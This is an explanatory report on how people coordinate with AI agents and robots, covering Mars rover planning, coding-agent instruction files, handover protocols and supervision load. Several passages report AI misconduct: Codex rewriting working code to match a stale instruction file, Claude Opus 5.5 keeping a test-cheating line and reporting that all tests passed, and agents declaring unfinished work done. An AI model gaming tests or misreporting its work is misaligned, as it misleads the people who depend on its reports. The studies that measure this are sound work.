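NASA reports that on 8 and 10 December 2025 its Perseverance rover drove routes that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, had planned without input from human route planners. Claude did part of the rover planners' work by placing waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. According to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, from JPL, the laboratory that runs the rover, Claude had the same imagery and data that human planners rely on.

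Caltech Alumni's *NASA's Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model identified hazards using orbital images and terrain data. The best camera in orbit around Mars resolves about 25 or 30 centimetres per pixel, so a rock that size would fill a single pixel. Catching smaller obstacles on a route planned from such images still requires the rover's own cameras or a person looking at images from the ground.

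People did much of their work after the model had finished. *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that engineers reviewed the plan and made minor edits. They also checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in a digital twin, a detailed software copy of the rover. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

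The accounts differ on who translated the plan into Rover Markup Language, the format for the rover's commands. Particle.news says the engineers did, whereas Anthropic says Claude wrote the commands. If Claude only drew a route, a reviewer can compare it with the map, but if it also wrote the commands, somebody has to check that they match the route, and the simulation becomes much more important.

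Two successful drives are encouraging but too few to establish an error rate. Because the engineers edited the plan, the drives alone are also not enough to determine how the original would have done. And finding a safe path is one of the easier jobs to specify, because slopes and rocks matter in the same way whatever the geologists hope to find at the end. A model that had to choose between two rocks would need the reasons the documentarian wrote down.

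### Robot operators and science experts in MOSAIC

A much smaller team can also divide the work between people who know the machines and people who know the aim. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a field trial in which five robots searched rough ground as if prospecting on the Moon. Three fast robots scouted, and two slower ones carried instruments for analysing rock and soil. One operator supervised all five from a desk with six screens. Geologists at a second workstation studied the incoming data and asked for follow-up measurements.

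A geologist and an operator worked together whenever a robot was about to take a measurement. The robot stopped and sent a picture of the target, and the geologist touched the exact point to measure, without needing to know about the arm's joints. The operator then adjusted the arm's position in three dimensions so that the instrument could work there and the joints could reach. The operator didn't need to know why the geologist had chosen that grain over the one beside it.

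The operator also set the robots' objectives based on the geologists' advice about what to do next. This was liaison work, although the operator also drove the robots and cleared their faults. The team completed 82.3% of its tasks even though one robot failed completely. The paper credits this to a single operator, but the geologists' judgement was also part of the system.

MOSAIC's record of an objective shows what got through to the robots. It has fields for a location, a type of task, the assigned robot, past attempts and a number for mission value, but none for a reason. To choose its next objective, each robot adds up rewards and penalties:

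*utility* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a feature, such as the robot's suitability for the task, the distance or the battery use, and each *w* is a weight that the operator can set. In an invented example, a measurement adds 10 points and each metre of travel subtracts 0.1. A rock 20 metres away scores 8 and a rock 50 metres away scores 5, so the robot goes to the nearer one. The geologists may care far more about the farther one, perhaps because it could disprove their theory. The researchers did not have the system calculate scientific value at run time because this was too complex, so a person had to step in when the nearer rock was the wrong choice.

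The operator could at least step in easily. They could see each robot's planned path and current step, and could move, reassign or delete an objective on the map. Finished objectives stayed visible but faded, so the operator could reopen one if the geologists wanted another measurement.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many AI agents accept ordinary text, so the liaison can give them the reasons for a task as well as the steps. The best-studied case is software, where coding agents, which write and change programs, read a file of standing instructions when they start work on a project. The file is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active projects and found such a file in 26.3%.

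The typical set of instructions was 818 words long, and most of it was about how to write, build and test the code. By Zarzycki's estimate, 74% of the instructions gave no reason. AI models classified the statements and agreed with the human reviewer on a statement's subject only about half the time, so the exact share is uncertain. If the estimate is even roughly right, most projects tell their agents what to do without explaining why.

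Three controlled studies tested whether the files help. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, 2026) had OpenAI's Codex repeat 124 small changes that developers had already made, once with the file and once without. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026) tried four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known ones, and also compared files written by developers with files generated by the AI. Khatri (*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, 2026) ran two agents on 17 tasks with no file, with the whole file always in view, or with a set of reference pages to consult when needed.

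| Study | Tasks solved | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time down 28.6%, median output down 16.6% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, AI-written files | Down 0.5% and 2% on the two sets, within chance | Cost up 20% and 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | Up 2.4%, within chance | Cost up about 19% |
| Khatri | No detectable difference | Mostly unchanged |

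The time saving and the added cost are hard to reconcile. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and checked correctness only by looking at 50 of the results. The agent took less time and wrote less text, but the median for all text processed, including what the agent read, barely changed. Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost, and found that with Codex and a similar model, a task in the lesser-known projects cost 38 cents without a file and 54 cents with the developers' file, though both figures have wide margins of error.

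The extra cost arose because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched more files and used the tools named in the instructions. They used one tool an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Project overviews, which many guides recommend, didn't help the agents find the right file any sooner.

Khatri examined the tasks that agents nearly solved and found that the agents had failed because they lacked skill. In one task, an agent retried a request after it failed, when it should have renewed the login beforehand. A general guide to the project would not have included that solution. However, the study was small, and Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point improvement almost half the time.

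One piece of context did seem to matter, a warning in a project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in view and 1.7 times with the reference page. Average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri found this pattern after the fact, in a handful of tasks with one of the two agents, so it needs a proper test. It is plausible, though, because an agent can't learn how slow the tests are without running them.

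All three studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. An agent that reads code better should need even less description of it, but someone would still have to tell it that a customer expects a fix by Friday.

### Should people write everything down?

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, advises teams to write down whatever their agents should know. Its undated lesson on teams of people and agents tells them to "give agents broad context" and warns that anything unwritten or out of an agent's reach "doesn't exist" for that agent. Anthropic also says that people, never agents, should set the team's overall goal. The lesson gives no evidence for any of this.

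The advice is right about facts that exist only in people's heads. In the merge queue experiment, a few lines stating the release manager's order of priority greatly improved the agents' results, and the agents could not have found that order in the code. A geologist's reason for wanting two pictures is another such fact.

The case for giving an agent context is much weaker for facts it can look up. A description of the folders repeats what the agent will see when it opens them, and reading the description makes every run cost more. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that developers include only requirements that the project's existing documents don't already cover. The lesson would be more useful if it distinguished giving the agent broad access to records from putting them all in front of it at once. To decide whether to supply a fact, a liaison can consider whether the machine could find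 it by itself in time, and how much harm it would do before then.

### When the instructions are out of date

More writing also means more text that can become outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found a real project whose instruction file described an old version of a major component for 13 days after the developers had replaced it. They then built 40 small projects in which the instructions specified one convention, such as a format for amounts of money, and all the existing code followed another.

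The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code noticed and reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the information arrives. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions more weight than tool output, so that hostile text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. The model therefore gives an old description of the code more weight than the code itself.

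One added sentence fixed most of the problem by telling the agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it, and to point out each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Those reports give the team a list of lines to correct.

The sentence works because the file was the outdated source in every project. If a team adopted a new rule on Monday and planned to convert the old code over the next month, the same sentence would lead the agents to ignore the new rule. Agents need to follow whichever source people update first, and a liaison can identify that source only by knowing how the team works. For the convoy, this morning's word from the aid agency should take precedence over the schedule on the drone's map, even though the schedule looks more official.

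### Rewriting a vague order

The liaison asks the commander what worries them about the south road. The commander says a vehicle might reach the crossing while the convoy is on it, and the convoy needs eight minutes' warning to stop. The drone was also due to photograph the river bank that morning, but that can wait.

| Part | The new order |
|---|---|
| Goal | Warn the commander at least eight minutes before any vehicle from the south could reach the crossing |
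| Reason | The convoy can't turn round once it's on the crossing |
| Priority | The road comes before the photographs of the river bank |
| Limit | Stay inside the assigned airspace and above 300 metres |
| Condition for asking | Ask if cloud hides the road, or if a vehicle's markings are unreadable from 300 metres |

The drone's software can't use a time of eight minutes, so the liaison and the operator convert it to a distance. The fastest traffic on that road travels at about 60 kilometres an hour, or one kilometre a minute, so the operator sets the software to report any vehicle within eight kilometres.

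The software then displays its planned route, a long loop at 300 metres that passes the far end of the road once every 12 minutes. A fast vehicle could enter the road just after one pass and reach the crossing before the next. The commander's request was sound, but the translation specified how far to look and not how often. The operator changes the route to a tight circle at 600 metres, where the camera can see the whole stretch at once, and plans to descend when a vehicle appears.

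Nobody enters the reason into the software, so the operator keeps it on a note beside the screen. If a group of people starts carrying something heavy towards the crossing on foot, the software won't report them because they aren't a vehicle. An operator who knows only the distance might ignore them too, but one who has read the reason will call the commander.

Finally, the operator records the new route, deletes the old one and decides when the order ends. It should end when the last vehicle is across, rather than at 12:10, when the convoy is due to have crossed. If the liaison holds the convoy for 15 minutes, its last vehicles could still be on the crossing at 12:10, with the drone on its way to the river bank.

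## What to report, when to report it, and how to hand over

The drone's operator sees a group of people on foot carrying something heavy towards the crossing. The operator can call the commander at once, or wait until the commander asks how the road looks. Sending information unasked is called push, and sending it only on request is called pull.

Pull, where the commander asks for information, keeps the channel quiet but works only if the commander knows there is something to ask about. A commander worried about vehicles is unlikely to ask about people on foot. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes the general point that information has to reach the team member who needs it, even if others on the team already have it. Push, where the sender reports without being asked, avoids this problem, but the sender has to guess what others need and interrupts them when the guess is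 wrong.

Pull is also slower than push because it takes two messages, a question and an answer. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment in which 20 three-person crews flew a simulated drone, half communicating by voice and half by text. A text message waited an average of 10.5 seconds before its recipient opened it, so a question and its answer would spend about 21 seconds waiting, not counting the typing. At 200 knots, an aircraft flies more than a nautical mile in that time. Crews with shorter delays scored higher.

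Good crews seem to ask for less information and volunteer more as they get to know the work. According to Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, high-performing teams ask fewer questions because members send all the information their teammates need before anyone has to ask. In a second experiment by Cooke and colleagues, crews volunteered more updates about their own status as the five missions went on. Their questions about each other's status fell from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission, though that fall could be due to chance.

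A liaison can decide what to report unprompted by weighing the interruption against the expected harm of staying silent. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the commander needs a fact, and missing it would delay the convoy by an hour. Staying silent then causes an average delay of six minutes, so a ten-second interruption is well worth it. A routine battery reading isn't worth the interruption until the battery runs low.

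### A synthetic pilot joins two people

Researchers in Arizona and at the US Air Force Research Laboratory used the same simulated drone to test whether a machine could take part in this kind of exchange. They replaced the crew's pilot with software that read and wrote text messages. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) presents the main comparison, and the 2016 report describes it in more detail.

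The synthetic pilot was a cognitive model, a program built to imitate how people remember, read and decide. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it predates today's language models. Its two human crewmates were a navigator and a photographer. For each target, the three had to complete a short exchange in order and on time:

1. The navigator told the pilot about the next target and its limits on speed and altitude.
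2. The pilot and the photographer agreed on a speed and altitude that would suit the camera.
3. The photographer told the others whether the picture was good.

Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets per mission. Ten crews had the synthetic pilot and ten had an inexperienced human pilot. In the other ten, a researcher flew the drone and followed a script to request and pass on information at the right moments. The table gives averages.

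| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The gap in mission scores between the synthetic and novice crews could be due to chance. But the synthetic crews were clearly less efficient at the targets, and their mission scores fell between the first mission and the last, while the expert's crews improved. Technical faults explain some of these problems. In four missions the synthetic pilot stopped responding to its crewmates, and the researchers had to estimate those scores statistically.

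The expert's crews are the most interesting for anyone thinking of appointing a liaison. Their navigators and photographers were as inexperienced as everyone else's, but seem to have worked better because the expert asked for and gave information at the right moments. The expert also flew better than the novices, so communication doesn't explain all of the difference.

### Anticipating needs and recovering from surprises

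*Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), a later study of the same drone task, equates anticipating a crewmate's needs with pushing information (sending it unasked) rather than pulling it (asking for it). Cooke and colleagues concluded that the synthetic crews fell short by that standard because they pulled information more than they pushed it.

Their counts support only part of this. The synthetic crews did send the fewest status updates and repeat the most requests, but they also asked the fewest questions about each other's status, 5.5 in the first mission and 5.8 in the last. The novice crews went from 14.2 to 7.4. The human crews asked a lot at first and learned to manage with less, whereas the synthetic crews hardly changed. They lacked that learning more than any particular balance between pushing and pulling information.

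The researchers also gave the crews unexpected problems, which they called roadblocks, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds that an expert's crew would overcome a roadblock were about four times those of a novice crew and seven times those of a synthetic crew. That puts the synthetic crews' odds at about 60% of the novice crews', but with so few crews, a gap that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.19).

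*Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, a later paper, cites earlier work in which crews with an artificial agent communicated more rigidly and then did worse at unexpected barriers. This summary is firmer than the original comparison with novice crews, which only hints at such a gap, so it may draw on a later analysis.

The novice crews may also have been working below their best. The synthetic pilot couldn't connect facts spread over several messages, so the researchers told all 30 crews to put everything about a target in one message. Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021), in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, compared these crews with earlier ones that had no such rule. Each earlier crew settled on its own order and often left out limits that didn't apply. A navigator could write "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5"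 and rely on crewmates to read it as a speed, an altitude and a radius. The 30 crews varied their order much less and spelled out even the limits that didn't apply. Bibyk and colleagues think the freedom to develop a routine may have helped the earlier text crews do better than some of the later ones.

A fixed format is still useful, especially for newcomers. Someone who knows the crew's habits will read a missing speed limit as "no limit", but someone who has just arrived can't tell whether there is no limit or the navigator forgot to report one. Leaving the entry out saves time during a shift, but it's safer to write "none" at a handover.

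People's expectations may also have mattered. In the second experiment, the researchers told half of the 20 crews that their pilot was a computer, though every pilot was human. Those crews made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews, but the overall difference could have been due to chance. When asked a rather leading question afterwards, nearly all of those told the pilot was a computer said they had suspected a person. If the effect is real, some of what happens around a synthetic pilot comes from what the crew believes about it.

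### Do language models have the same gap?

A current language model could handle facts spread over several messages, so its crewmates wouldn't need to follow the one-message rule. Anticipating what they need would be harder for it. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on 240 team tasks and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts.

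The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of the tests of sharing and seeking information, and 73% of the tests that required acting on a need nobody had mentioned. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, passed 30% and 16% respectively.

One of the harder tests put the model in a university's purchasing team. A supplier emailed that prices would rise 9% on Monday, the day a colleague on leave had planned to place an order for £18,640. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 protected its own orders but never opened the queue. In another task, a colleague's surgery list put a patient with a latex allergy fourth, although the rules required him to go first. This time Opus found the mistake and Astra never opened the list.

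In nearly all of these failures, the model did not notice the need. In a closer study of six models, this was true of 88 of 91 failures, and when a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of those models took the initiative less often when busy, in 72% of runs on a busy day compared with 92% on a quiet one. A liaison could help by telling an agent where to look, for example by having it check absent colleagues' orders whenever a supplier announces a price change.

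Models can also be poor at getting facts from someone who has stopped talking. In one task, the team had to pool clues to work out which driver had caused a crash. Every flagship model named the right driver when its teammates cooperated, but the models got it right in only 20% of runs when a teammate with a key fact became upset and went quiet.

Results with people are mixed. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested a language model as the facilitator of group discussions in which members held different facts. Groups with the model shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. A single message in place of a facilitator produced a smaller increase that could have been due to chance. It seems that someone has to keep asking members for what they know, though sharing more facts doesn't guarantee a better decision.

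In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), people who received steady advice from a language model during a simulated search rescued more victims per step but no more in total. Experienced participants kept checking their surroundings while they used the advice, but novices relied on it more and may have lost track of the situation.

The gap has probably narrowed for the best models. But the teammates in the 240 tasks were scripts and other AI models, and none of these experiments compared a language-model crew with an all-human crew facing the same surprises. Giving a current model the synthetic pilot's role would be a much better test.

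### How much of its reasoning a machine should show

If a machine reports only its next action, people have to guess the rest. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed that an agent's display should have three levels, based on the three levels of situation awareness. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes this framework in its survey of earlier reviews.

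| Level | What the agent shows | In the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | It is tracking a vehicle and will descend to 300 metres |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it considered | It can't read the markings from 600 metres, and 300 is the lowest it may fly |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | It will probably read the markings within two minutes, unless dust hides them |

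The second level can change what people do. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied with a route planner twice as often when they could see why it recommended redirecting a drone. But compliance is desirable only when the planner is right, so a proper test has to include some bad advice.

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2016. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent offered a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant worked with level 1 alone, then with levels 1 and 2, and with all three, in separate blocks of missions.

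| Display | Accuracy in choosing a plan | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Lowest | Baseline | Baseline |
| Levels 1 and 2 | Higher | No increase | No increase |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Highest | No increase | No increase |

The result is encouraging because the agent made the kind of mistakes a liaison is there to catch. A person who sees only "take the northern route" has no reasoning to check. If the agent adds that it chose the route for speed, a person who knows that the commander cares more about staying hidden can immediately see what is wrong.

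Earlier studies had found that extra transparency took people more time and effort, so achieving the gain without that extra work may depend on a well-designed display. The participants were also choosing between two plans, one mission at a time, while a liaison with a dozen machines would have far more reasoning to read. For routine messages, one reason and one doubt are probably enough, with the rest available on request.

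### Who starts the exchange

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, on the most complex tasks, its coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

As users gained experience, they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They also let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, up from roughly 20%. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving every action and started watching for when they needed to step in.

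About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In those cases the person knew something the agent needed but hadn't asked for, perhaps because nothing the agent had seen suggested a question. As in the purchasing task, an agent can ask many questions and still miss the important one.

These are Anthropic's own figures for its own product, and they don't show whether the agent's questions were worth asking. A liaison can still use the method by keeping a list of every question an agent asks and every correction a person makes. A correction that comes up three times belongs in the agent's standing instructions.

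### Handing over patients with I-PASS

A handover is a large push under time pressure. The outgoing person knows more than they can say, and the incoming person doesn't yet know what to ask. Hospitals face this at every change of shift, and I-PASS, a protocol for handing over patients, is one of the best-tested answers. Its letters stand for five parts:

- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is, so that the listener knows at once whom to worry about.
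- **P**atient summary: what has happened and what the plan is.
- **A**ction list: what remains to be done, by whom and by when.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might happen next and what to do if it does.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

Amy Starmer and colleagues tested the protocol at nine children's hospitals and reported the results in 2014. They compared 10,740 admissions from before and after each hospital introduced it.

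| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from care that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

Every hospital in the trial adopted the new protocol, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes over the same months. It is some reassurance that unpreventable injuries, in the third row, barely changed, because they would probably have fallen too if the later patients had simply been healthier or the staff had recorded less. Errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals, so the protocol doesn't guarantee an improvement. The hospitals also introduced workshops, practice sessions and observers along with the five letters, so a team that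 copies only the letters shouldn't expect the same result.

The last two parts are the easiest to skip when people are in a hurry to leave. In the contingency plans, the outgoing doctor passes on worries that a list of facts can leave out. The synthesis lets the outgoing doctor hear a misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it.

### When an AI agent hands over to itself

An AI agent's working memory is limited and fills up on a long task. The software around the agent then has the model write a summary, clears the memory and starts again from the summary. In Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in September 2025, the summary keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, but drops repeated messages and old tool output. The agent also gets back the five files it opened most recently.

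Anthropic warned that an aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. The late fuel delivery is one such detail. If the agent has to summarise several times, it bases each summary on the previous one, so omissions and errors can build up.

Unlike a doctor's handover, this one leaves nobody to check and correct the new session's understanding once the memory is cleared. The full record may still be on disk, but the new session will search it only if something in the summary suggests there is more to find.

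Blanking out old tool output may be a better way to save space than writing a summary. In 2025, Tobias Lindenbauer and colleagues tested this on a standard set of programming tasks, keeping all of the agent's own reasoning and actions. The method cost about half as much as keeping everything and solved about as many tasks as summarising did. With one large model, Qwen3-Coder, it solved 54.8% of tasks, against 53.8% with nothing removed. It probably works because an agent can run a tool again if it needs the output. Facts from people need more protection than facts from tools, because the agent can't run a meeting again.

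Anthropic found that, on projects lasting many sessions, a new session sometimes saw a lot of finished work and declared the whole job done. To prevent this, its engineers added a progress file and a list of features, each marked as working or not, which every session reads before it starts. This is much the same as the action list in I-PASS.

Even a complete record doesn't ensure a safe handover. Wu and colleagues gave models all the messages and files from a session in which a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a test. The flagship models passed 97% of these tasks when they started the work themselves and 81% when they took it over. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final code.

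Often the model that took over had seen the problem. In one task, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all the tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail.

In a small follow-up, the researchers showed the new model a list of what had changed. Tests that the earlier model had edited then survived in 1 of 18 runs, compared with 17 without the list. Lines written to handle one special input survived in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 without the list. A record of changes is therefore worth including in any handover between agents, but somebody also has to judge whether the changes were right. It would help if the note distinguished what the last holder had checked from what they had only reported.

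### From a situation report to a handover note

At 11:44 the convoy is waiting at the crossing and the truck is still coming. The liaison gives the commander a five-line report:

1. **Seen:** one truck on the south road, heading north, 4.7 kilometres from the crossing at 11:43.
2. **Guess:** it's the aid agency's late fuel delivery. Nobody has read its markings.
3. **Next:** at this speed it reaches the crossing at about 11:50.
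4. **Under way:** the convoy is holding on your order. The drone is descending to 300 metres to read the markings.
5. **Needed from you:** if we can't read them from there, may the operator ask for a lower pass?

The first and fourth lines cover Chen's level 1, and the third covers most of level 3. The second gives a possible explanation and the reason to doubt it. The report leaves out the drone's battery, its route and the software's score of 0.82, because none of them would change what the commander does in the next six minutes.

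The commander agrees to a lower pass. At 11:46 the operator finds that dust hides the markings, and headquarters calls the liaison away to another crossing. It would be better to hand over after the truck's identity is settled, but the liaison has no choice and gives the replacement a note that follows the five parts of I-PASS.

| Part | The note |
|---|---|
| Severity | Urgent. An unidentified truck reaches the crossing at about 11:50 |
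| Summary | The drone reported it at 11:40. The aid agency's fuel delivery is late and due on this road, so the truck could be theirs. The commander is holding the convoy because it can't turn round once it's on the crossing. Dust hid the markings at 11:46 |
| Actions | The operator has asked the airspace approver for a lower pass and has no answer yet. The agency is trying to reach its driver and will ring this phone, so keep it with you |
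| If things change | If the truck stops or turns off, tell the commander at once. If the agency says that its driver is on the road, ask exactly where, because this could still be a different truck. If anyone proposes firing, say that it may be an aid truck and get an acknowledgement |
| Receiver's synthesis | The replacement says what they now understand and what they will do first |

Most of the report's first four lines went into the summary, with the times added. The fifth line became an action because the commander has answered it but the approver hasn't. The handover also includes which phone the agency will ring. The commander didn't need to know that, but the replacement could miss the answer without it.

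The replacement reads the note and says, "The convoy can move at 11:56, when the fifteen minutes are up." The outgoing liaison explains that the 15-minute limit applies to holds ordered by the liaison. The commander ordered this one, so it lasts until the commander ends it. The liaison can also still order a separate hold. The note left out both points because the outgoing liaison knew the rules too well to think of writing them down.

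The replacement adds a line about the hold, takes the phone and says, "I have it." The outgoing liaison keeps the job until then, even while headquarters is waiting. The replacement then tells the commander and the drone's operator about the change, so that the approver's answer doesn't go to the outgoing liaison, who is already driving to another crossing.

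## How many machines one liaison can serve

Suppose headquarters gives the convoy's liaison more drones to follow, each watching its own road. Each drone needs the liaison for one minute, to check its report and explain it to a commander, and can then fly for four minutes without the liaison. In those four minutes the liaison can deal with four other drones, so one person can serve five.

Researchers call this estimate fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed it in 2003 for people who control robots, and refined it with Jacob Crandall and others in 2005. It needs two measurements, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) defines. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person takes to deal with it. Each robot takes up *IT* minutes of every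 *NT* + *IT*, so the number of robots that would fill a person's time is

*fan-out* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

The added one is the machine the person is dealing with while the others run by themselves.

Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, is often small. In a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), it was 2.30 with robots that could plan and 1.66 with robots that couldn't. Dividing one by the fan-out gives the share of a person's time that each robot takes, so planning reduced that share from about 60% to 43%. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns from adding simulated robots after about eight, a number they thought depended heavily on the task.

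These figures are for operators. A liaison also has to talk to the people at the other end, which lengthens the interaction time, so a number from an operator study is probably too high for a liaison.

### Time that the estimate leaves out

The simple formula assumes that the liaison turns to each drone the moment it needs attention and already knows what it has been doing. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated vehicles, and her colleague P. J. Mitchell corrected this in 2008 by adding waiting time (*WT*):

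*fan-out* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A machine may wait because the liaison is busy with another one, needs time to work out what is going on, or hasn't noticed that the machine needs help. Suppose each drone can work alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of the liaison's attention. If it also waits 20 seconds in the queue and another 40 while the liaison catches up on its situation, the liaison can serve three drones, since 4 / (1 + 1) + 1 = 3.

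In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of unmanned aircraft, including the time aircraft spend waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from the operator's loss of situation awareness. The number still fell by 36% in a highly automated version where the operator only handled exceptions. With more automation, the operator has to step in less often but knows less about the machine when they do.

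*FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out, an estimate of how many machines one person can manage, to choose drone fleets of 5, 10 and 15 for an experiment. Each drone needed a pilot about once every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including five to regain awareness. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. Five seconds may be enough to see that a drone is heading for a wall, but a liaison who has to remember which aid agency uses the road below would probably need longer.

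### A queue with one liaison

Fan-out is the point at which a person has no spare time, and waits become very long well before that. Suppose that a liaison takes an average of 30 seconds to deal with a request and can therefore handle 120 an hour. Sixty machines share this liaison, and their requests arrive at random. If the load is the number of requests per hour divided by 120, then

*mean wait* = 30 seconds × *load* / (1 − *load*)

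| Requests per machine per hour | Total per hour | Load | Mean wait before the liaison starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 1.5 | 90 | 75% | 90 seconds |
| 1.8 | 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 2.0 | 120 | 100% | No stable value |

Going from 1.5 to 1.9 requests an hour adds about a quarter to the work and makes the wait more than six times as long. At 2.0, the liaison can keep up only if each request arrives just as they finish the previous one. Idle time can't be made up later, because the liaison can't answer requests before they arrive, so the queue has no stable length.

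The formula assumes that machines send requests independently of one another, that the liaison handles them in order and takes no breaks, and that the time per request varies a lot around 30 seconds. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long. The formula also assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many machines are already waiting. If waiting machines instead stop work and send no more requests, the queue can't grow forever. At two requests per hour of working time, the mean wait would then be just under three minutes, with about six of the 60 machines stopped at any moment.

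Independence is usually the least realistic of these assumptions. A dust storm can hide several roads from several drones in the same minute. If all 60 machines request help at once, the last one waits almost half an hour, even if the liaison has been idle all morning.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper extrapolates this from measurements of a single robot, and warns that the averages do not bound how many alerts could occur at once or how long waits could be.

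### How a robotaxi asks a question

Robotaxis provide the largest current example of this kind of queue. When a car is unsure about something, its software can send a question to a person in a distant office, whom the companies call a remote assistant. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. In its reply to Markey, Waymo, which runs the largest American service, describes a process that goes roughly like this:

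1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently go on alone.
2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant who has the training for that type of question.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. A question may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean, or may require a suggested path around an obstacle.
4. The car decides whether to use the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.
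5. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

According to a description Waymo published in 2024, the assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the software has detected, and can rewind both. An exchange between the car and the assistant takes seconds on average, and the car's software resolves most requests before the assistant answers.

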